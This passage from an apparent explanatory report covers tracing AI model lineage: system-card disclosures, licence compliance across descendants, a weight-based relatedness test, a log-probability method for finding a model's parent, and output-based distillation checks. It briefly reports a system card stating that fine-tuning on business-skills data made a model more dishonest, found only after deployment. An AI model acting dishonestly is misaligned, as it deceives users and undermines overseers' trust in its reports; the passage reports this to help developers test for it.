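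System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, can link a trait to its source, which a list of ancestors doesn't do. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that a dataset meant to teach business skills to the previous model, Opus 4.7, had made it more dishonest. The problem was discovered only after deployment. Other developers with similar data can learn from such disclosures what to test.

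Ogawa and colleagues note that if a base model's licence sets conditions, checking compliance means tracing every generation of its descendants, not just the first. According to CSET, the EU's code of practice also requires providers to consider model propensities, and comparing a student with its controls is a direct way to measure them.

### Testing relatedness from the models themselves

When the record is missing or doubtful, the weights may show whether two models are related. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply the matrices that lead into and out of each block of the network to get a square matrix $M$ with $d$ rows. Training gives every such matrix a strong component along the identity matrix $I$, even in unrelated models, so they subtract it:

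$$R = M - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\,I$$

The remainder $R$ is specific to a model and its relatives. The score for two models is the average cosine similarity of their remainders. A score higher than that of every unrelated model in a comparison set is evidence that the two are related. With 19 independently trained models in that set, the chance of a false positive is at most 5%.

In experiments with small networks, the test perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from unrelated models. It also correctly sorted ten public models with the same architecture as Llama 2 into three relatives and seven unrelated models. It requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width, and it doesn't show which model came first. A developer could use the test before distillation to check whether an undocumented open model shares ancestry with the planned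 student.

Finding the direction of descent takes another kind of evidence. Ogawa and colleagues use the fact that fine-tuning makes a model's training examples more probable, and that its descendants inherit much of this increase. For each task $\tau$, they calculate

$$g_\tau(f, m) = \bar{S}_m(\tau) - \bar{S}_f(\tau)$$

where $\bar{S}_m(\tau)$ is the log-probability per token that model $m$ gives to the right answers, averaged over a set of examples of the task, and $\bar{S}_f(\tau)$ is the same for its possible parent $f$. Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on mathematics to make model A, then fine-tunes A on medicine to make model B. From A to B, only the medical score rises. From the base model to B, both scores rise, which suggests an intermediate generation. From B to A, the medical score falls, so B is unlikely to be the parent.

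In tests on 25 family trees, most with seven models, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time when it used the actual training examples. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a seven-model tree. The method requires the models' token probabilities and a complete list of the tasks in the family's history, and it does not handle merged models.

Neither approach is designed to reveal distillation. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, a student that learned from a teacher but started with fresh weights counted as unrelated to it, however closely it copied the teacher's behaviour. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models' outputs instead, using 250 runs of each model, and works even when the models share no weights. But similar outputs only suggest a relationship, which the tester has to investigate by other means. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025)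 offers an exact statistical test of whether a model was trained independently of an earlier one. The test needs at least part of the earlier model's training data, including the order the model saw it in, so an outside investigator depends on what that model's developer recorded and is willing to share.
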